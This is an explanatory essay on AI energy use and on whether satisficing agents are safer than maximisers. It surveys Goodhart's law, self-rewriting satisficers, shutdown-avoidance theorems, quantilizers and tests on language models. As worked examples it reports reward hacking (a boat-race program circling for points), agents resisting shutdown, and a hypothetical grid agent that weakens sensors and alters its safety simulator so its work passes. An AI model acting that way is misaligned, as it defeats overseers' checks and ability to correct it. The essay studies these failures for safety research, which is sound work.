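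The figure for short answers is the most reliable, because five independent estimates for widely used systems agree to within a factor of 1.8. Estimates for reasoning range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten that Bahi used come from a single study that modelled energy use rather than measuring it. The figure for agents comes from one analyst's records of his own use.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured energy use directly and found that a response to a reasoning problem used 4,625 joules on average, or about 1.3 watt-hours, which was 25 times as much as a response in ordinary conversation. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the ratio was 23. That model used 2.1 times as much energy per token on the reasoning problems, so it must have generated about 11 times as many tokens.

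Energy per token can rise as an answer gets longer, because the model has to keep everything it has written in memory, and the hardware can then serve fewer users at once. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a token near the end of a very long answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one among the first 8,000 or so. It also reports that reasoning helped least where a model already scored well without it. Together, these findings suggest that the final tokens of a long answer to an easy question use more energy for little benefit.

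By contrast, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found almost the same energy per token with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the energy for an AIME problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules because the model wrote 75 per cent more tokens. Even with reasoning off, it wrote nearly 6,000 tokens per problem, so the setting does not guarantee a short answer. The higher figure equals 87 watt-hours, far more than Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer. Ratios are safer to compare than absolute figures, which depend heavily on the hardware and how it is used.

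Cheaper tokens do not always lower a user's bill. In the invented example, a user who values a right answer at 1 dollar should buy 2,000 tokens when the price is 10 dollars per million, which costs her 2 cents. If the price drops to 1 dollar per million, 2,000 tokens give her a net value of 79.8 cents and 20,000 give her 80 cents, so she should buy 20,000 and will still pay 2 cents. If the price drops only to 1.10 dollars, she should still buy 20,000, the largest budget, and her bill rises to 2.2 cents. She is better off in both cases, but she uses the saving to buy more accuracy instead of reducing her bill.

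The same can happen with energy when people hand over larger tasks. Google reported that the energy for its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Someone who switched from asking short questions to giving an agent the whole job would still use about 13 times as much energy as before, even if the agent's energy use had also fallen 33-fold. In an example from Bahi, one agent task accounts for 85 per cent of the energy used in a day that also includes twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document and two images.

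## Would an AI that aims for good enough be safer than one that maximises?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a powerful AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would never have a reason to stop, because any metal, energy or land that people kept for themselves could go into making more. If its goal were to make only nine, it could stop there and leave the rest of the world alone. Many people have therefore hoped that an AI with a limited target would be safer.

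A limited target might also make mistakes in the goal less harmful. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the agent a measure that roughly tracks it. The harder the agent pushes that measure up, the more the mistakes may matter. Both hopes have some merit, but a target alone guarantees very little. There are stronger arguments for limiting how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour.

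### How bad can Goodhart's law get?

Pushing a measure too hard risks the failure described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program earned points at checkpoints, so it circled endlessly collecting them and never finished the race.

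The optimiser's curse is a mild case, because it may cause nothing worse than disappointment. To find out when optimising a measure does real harm, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the measure *M* as the true goal *G* plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which is how often very large errors occur. Suppose the true values of an agent's options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors average 0.1. The agent picks at random from the options that score highest on the measure. The table compares thin-tailed exponential errors with heavy-tailed power-law errors, where the chance of an error larger than *x* here falls as $x^{-2.5}$.

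| Options the agent keeps | Average true value, thin tail | Average true value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 1 in 55 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Best 1 in 745 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Best 1 in 2,600 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Best 1 in 314,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

When errors follow the heavy-tailed power law, the pickiest agent does hardly better than one that chooses at random. To score at least 10, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless option needs an error of at least 10. Under the power law, the first error is only 1.3 times as likely as the second, so a huge score is almost no evidence of the option's true value. With exponential errors, the ratio is about 22,000, however high the score.

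El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is merely useless and "strong" when it does harm. Neither applies if the goal has a much heavier tail than the error, because the measure then becomes an excellent guide among the top options. In the worst case, the errors have heavier tails for worse options. The expected true value can then fall without limit as the agent optimises, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance for every option.

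They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how quickly the user would get hooked on whatever the program had shown before. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the version best for the user scored 56,539.

These results favour a modest target when errors have heavy tails, provided that the designer knows roughly where the decline begins. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough guide is that, with a correlation of 0.99, it is risky to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent of options. But in one of their examples, the harm starts only at about the top one in four million. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find where the decline begins in advance, because that would require writing down the true goal. They conclude that developers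 of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation, and they think the strong form of the law is a plausible default. Their choice of default is a judgement about how large the errors are likely to be, which nobody has measured. And if designers don't know where the decline begins, they don't know where to put the limit either.

Setting a target for the measure also has no effect on how the agent reaches it. The CoastRunners program could have earned any modest score by circling.

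### The satisficer that rewrites itself

The best-known objection to satisficing machines comes from the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. His *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is met once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten.

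Now suppose that this agent can change its own program. A maximiser with the same utility function always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So, unless somebody punishes maximisers for being maximisers,

$$E(U \mid \text{a maximiser does the job}) \geq E(U \mid \text{a satisficer does the job})$$

A satisficer may find it difficult to work out a good plan but easy to rewrite itself. In that case, it can reach its target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the planning to its new self. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have ruled out every version of this strategy.

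The inequality shows that the satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would become one. An agent that has already found an ordinary way to make nine paperclips has no reason to look for another. But a reader signing as BruceyB found a case in which rewriting itself as a maximiser is the agent's only acceptable move.

Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, is about to go on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected number is therefore

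$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9 = 8.5$$

which is too low. If she turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 9$$

So she meets her target only by ceasing to be a satisficer.

One reply is that Sally could decide beforehand to refuse the 9 and stick to it. An agent that chooses whole plans and keeps to them doesn't need to rewrite itself. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. That is true on this show, where only the best plan reaches 9. With a target of 8.5, both plans would have passed and Sally would have had no reason to change. The argument is strongest when the agent can barely reach the target, so a designer has good reason to set it low, though she may not know how hard a target will be for the agent.

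An AI with a low target could still create a maximiser. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer might build a helper to gather resources, and that the helper might keep gathering them after the satisficer had reached its target.

### Capping the average or capping the prize

Much of the disagreement about Armstrong's argument came from two different ideas of a limited target. The agent may be content when its expected utility reaches 9, so that anything above 9 adds nothing:

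$$\min\left(E[U],\, 9\right)$$

Or it may count each outcome as worth at most 9, and then maximise the average:

$$E\left[\min(U,\, 9)\right]$$

With a cap on each outcome, Sally values 10 paperclips at 9. Her expected utility is 8.5 whether she rewrites herself or not, and she has nothing to gain. The two rules also treat gambles very differently:

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 |
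|---|---|---|
| Get 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$, otherwise none | 10 | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ |
| Make 10, with a 1% chance of losing them all | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Make 1,000 and guard them, with a 0.01% chance of losing them all | 999.9 | 8.9991 |

An agent that caps only its expected utility accepts any plan in the table, including the gamble that almost certainly leaves it with nothing. An agent that caps the utility of each outcome rejects that gamble, but it is still a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the seller whose utility has only two values. If it can't get nine paperclips for certain, it prefers 1,000 guarded paperclips to ten unguarded ones. Armstrong imagined it obsessively counting the paperclips it already has. If extra guards, spares and recounts each add a little certainty, an agent with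 a goal of nine paperclips can still have reason to keep adding them without limit.

If a designer tried to repair the first rule by requiring that expected utility never fall below 9 again, Armstrong argued, the agent could blind itself or switch itself off. It would then receive no more information, so its expected utility could never drop.

### Which acceptable plan?

Another problem is that an agent with a cap on its expected utility will often have many plans that are good enough, and nothing in its goal determines which one it carries out. In 2015 Armstrong gave the example of a satisficer that can meet its target by pressing a button. It could press the button and stop, or it could turn the universe into cream cheese first and then press the button.

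Simon's renter had the same gap in her rule, since the order of the viewings determined which flat she took. This did little harm because every flat on her list was ordinary, but a powerful agent's list may include plans that no person would consider.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches on a railway. If both trains turn, they crash. The designers have tested the agent's values and know that they differ from human values in at most one of the four possible states:

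| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A maximiser with these values will certainly cause the crash. A satisficer with a target of 0.8 has two acceptable plans, one of which is the crash. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin, it has a 50% chance of causing the crash, which is a lower risk than the maximiser's but still too high for a system that runs a railway.

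Such a goal can pass even a very strict test. Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that allows even one disagreement will let some catastrophic goal through. In a version where states vary continuously, some catastrophic goal passes no matter how small the permitted disagreement is. But they proved only that such goals exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they admit that the one they constructed for the continuous case isn't very natural.

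Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studied how agents behave across a range of goals. He first proved that, in many environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. He then extended the result to a wide class of decision rules he calls "retargetable", which can include satisficing. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

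Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on gives the agent a choice of three. The agent assigns the utilities 10, 9, 2 and 1 to the four outcomes, in any of the 24 possible orders. A maximiser accepts shutdown only in the 6 orders where being off has utility 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 picks at random between the two outcomes that meet it. Being off is one of those two in 12 orders, and in those orders the satisficer accepts shutdown half the time. Averaged over all 24 orders, both agents stay on three times in four, so by this measure satisficing is no safer than maximising. With 99 outcomes open to an agent that stays on, both would stay on 99 times in 100.

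The example relies on three assumptions:

- Staying on leaves more outcomes open than being switched off.
- Every way of assigning the utilities to the outcomes counts equally.
- The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that pass.

Real designers don't choose goals at random, and the philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts that such theorems show much about the systems people will build. The third assumption is also easy to change. A designer could make "switch off when asked" an acceptable outcome and have the agent consider it first. A satisficer would then always accept shutdown, even if it valued another outcome more, whereas a maximiser would accept only if being off were the best outcome. Satisficing allows this safe choice, but the designer still has to add the rule that the agent considers shutdown first.

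### Quantilizers

The computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed one such rule in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans that experienced signallers actually choose. It has a setting *q* between 0 and 1, and decides in three steps:

1. It ranks the plans by its measure, from best to worst.
2. It keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution.
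3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely each was in the base distribution.

If $\gamma(a)$ is the base probability of plan *a*, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative, its expected harm therefore satisfies

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is the probability that it chooses *a*. Suppose that signallers cause a crash once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will cause one at most once in 10,000, because $10^{-6}/0.01 = 10^{-4}$. The designer doesn't have to know which plans lead to a crash. The bound holds even if, as on the railway, the agent gives the crash its highest score.

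No other rule with the same guarantee does better on the measure. If the designer can't tell which plans are harmful, all she can do is limit how much more likely the agent makes each plan. The agent then scores highest by making the top plans as likely as the limit allows and dropping the rest.

Simon's renter is a kind of quantilizer. If one flat in ten meets her standard, and she views flats in random order and takes the first one that meets it, she is choosing at random from the top tenth of the market. Viewing ordinary flats in an ordinary order protects her from strange choices, but a satisficer that invents its own plans lacks that protection.

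The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the railway agent's base distribution gave all four switch settings equal probability, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would choose between going straight and crashing, and would crash half the time. The designer therefore needs a good record of safe behaviour, which may not exist for a task nobody has done before.

A smaller *q* makes the agent more likely to find rare good plans, but it also weakens the safety bound. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, *q* has to be about one in a million before the agent is likely to find it. A base risk of $10^{-6}$ then gives a bound of 1 on the agent's risk, which is no protection. Risk also adds up if a quantilizer has to choose many times. At a risk of $10^{-4}$ per decision, 10,000 decisions could cause one crash on average.

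Quantilizing gives even less protection against harm that takes several steps. If an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately with *q* = 0.01, it can make a particular sequence of steps $100^5$, or ten billion, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing complete plans would be safer, but the number of plans grows so quickly with the length of the task that the agent soon can't rank them all.

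### Aiming at a target and not above it

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and others have tried a different approach in a project called SatisfIA. Their aspiration-based agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. A satisficer that needs at least nine paperclips would accept a plan that yields a billion, whereas an aspiration-based agent with a target of nine would count that plan as missing the target by almost a billion.

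One of their examples is an agent that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there in time with a probability of two thirds. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. It can also stay at home. If its target is 4 apples on average, it has several ways to hit it:

| Plan | Possible results | Average | Standard deviation |
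|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, and buy two packs one time in three, otherwise one | 3 or 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Take public transport and buy two packs if it arrives in time | 0 or 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Stay at home one time in three, otherwise walk and buy two packs | 0 or 6 | 4 | 2.8 |

To keep the average right over several steps, the agent adjusts its target as it learns what has happened. Taking public transport can lead to an average of 2 to 4 apples, depending on what the agent would buy. A target of 3 is the middle of that range. If the agent reaches the market in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, so it aims for the new middle, 4.5. If it arrives too late, it gets none, so its average over both cases is still $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4.5 = 3$. Heitzig and his colleagues proved that this method always hits the target on average, provided that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly and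 the target lies between the lowest and highest averages it can achieve.

An aspiration-based agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. An agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could do so by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of four million apples meets a target of four apples on average. The advantage of such a target is that many plans can meet it, whereas a maximiser usually has only one best plan, or a few. The agent can then choose among the acceptable plans by other criteria, such as how much the results vary or how much the plan changes the world. Its safety depends on those criteria, and its designers are still working out which to use.

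They also want to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns. Developers of today's language models instead train a single network to learn both what the world is like and how to act in it.

### Tests on language models

Best-of-*K* sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, is close to quantilizing. The model generates *K* answers, and the software returns the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to imitate people's preferences. With 100 samples, no answer is more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original model, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as high. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has the same bound.

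*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, but requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a minimum threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of answers harmless if they scored −12 or more for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The paper argues that a higher score adds little beyond that level.

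SITAlign works while the model is writing. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next token and estimates the rewards that the finished answer would earn with each. It then multiplies the probability of each candidate *z* by

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i\, Q_i(z)\right)$$

where $Q_i$ is the estimate for reward *i*, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour. The weight $\lambda_i$ is fixed at 1 for the main reward. For each of the others it is zero if the answer is already on course to pass, and rises if it isn't.

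The paper compares SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. On questions from a safety dataset, SITAlign's answers equalled or beat the weighted-sum method's for helpfulness more often, by a margin of 22.3 per cent, and still met the threshold for harmlessness. When the second reward was for humour instead of harmlessness, the margin was about 10 per cent. As expected, the weighted-sum method scored higher on the rewards that SITAlign only had to keep above a minimum.

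GPT-4 helped choose the threshold and then judged the answers, so the test would not reveal any mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently. The threshold also applies to an average, so an answer that is equally likely to score −2 or −22 passes with an average of −12, even though −22 is far below the minimum. SITAlign is also not a satisficer in Simon's sense, because it still maximises its main reward. The paper leaves open whether thresholds would prevent the damage caused by optimising a reward too far, which is the most important question for safety.

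In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models would keep to a target they were given, using a series of simulations called BioBlue. In some, the model had to hold a quantity near a target over many rounds, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to manage several quantities or goals at once.

The models seemed to understand the tasks and often did well at first. Some continued to do well until the end. In other runs, a model began to increase a quantity without limit after a long period of sensible choices, or attended to one goal and neglected the rest. The model usually didn't recover. These failures were most common when it had several goals to balance.

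Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that the models have an underlying bias towards maximising a single quantity. A simpler explanation is that a model tends to continue patterns in its own earlier moves, so a few increases in a row lead to more. The simulations were very simple, and newer models may do better. Either way, writing a target into a model's instructions does not make it a satisficer, and a short test would have missed the problem.

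### Limiting what the agent can do

If designers can't specify the right goal, they can limit how effectively the agent pursues the wrong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for this by comparing two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but only the second is competent enough to be dangerous.

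They apply the idea to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages happen because sensors detect a problem and shut part of the grid down, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent that made random changes would get hardly any of them accepted.

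Could the designers prevent this by describing what they want in more detail? Marklund and colleagues derived a minimum for how much information a safe reward would have to contain. It depends on the lowest acceptable value *v*, on the value *b* that an agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary reward (plus a margin for chance), and on *p*, the highest probability that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome:

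$$\text{bits} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4. The designers then need at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, if *p* is one in a million, and at least half a terabyte if *p* is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan would have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

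Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the numbers would stay large, but people clearly generalise much more than that. For example, someone who has learned that blackouts are bad doesn't have to learn it again for each city.

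The paper's other main result concerns a limited agent. Instead of always taking the plan with the highest reward, this agent starts from a harmless set of plans with probabilities $P_0(\pi)$ and shifts them towards higher rewards:

$$P(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda\, \hat{r}(\pi)}$$

Here $\hat{r}(\pi)$ is the reward the agent expects from plan $\pi$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 2, no plan can become more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as it was, so the agent has a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information the designers supply, some combination of reward and optimisation strength lets the agent do better than the best plan chosen without that information. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", requires only that some of the harmless plans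 are better than others.

The proof shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it. Developers already use similar limits when they keep a model close to its original behaviour during training or stop the training early, and they choose how strong to make these limits mostly by trial and error. Trial and error works if too much optimisation produces a visibly worse chatbot, but it is a poor method if the first sign of trouble could be a blackout.

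An agent limited to staying close to what people already do will also rarely find what they have missed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce this problem by correcting the reward as they watch the agent work, and by having the agent ask when it is unsure. Their theorems assume a reward fixed in advance, so they don't show how much such corrections would help.
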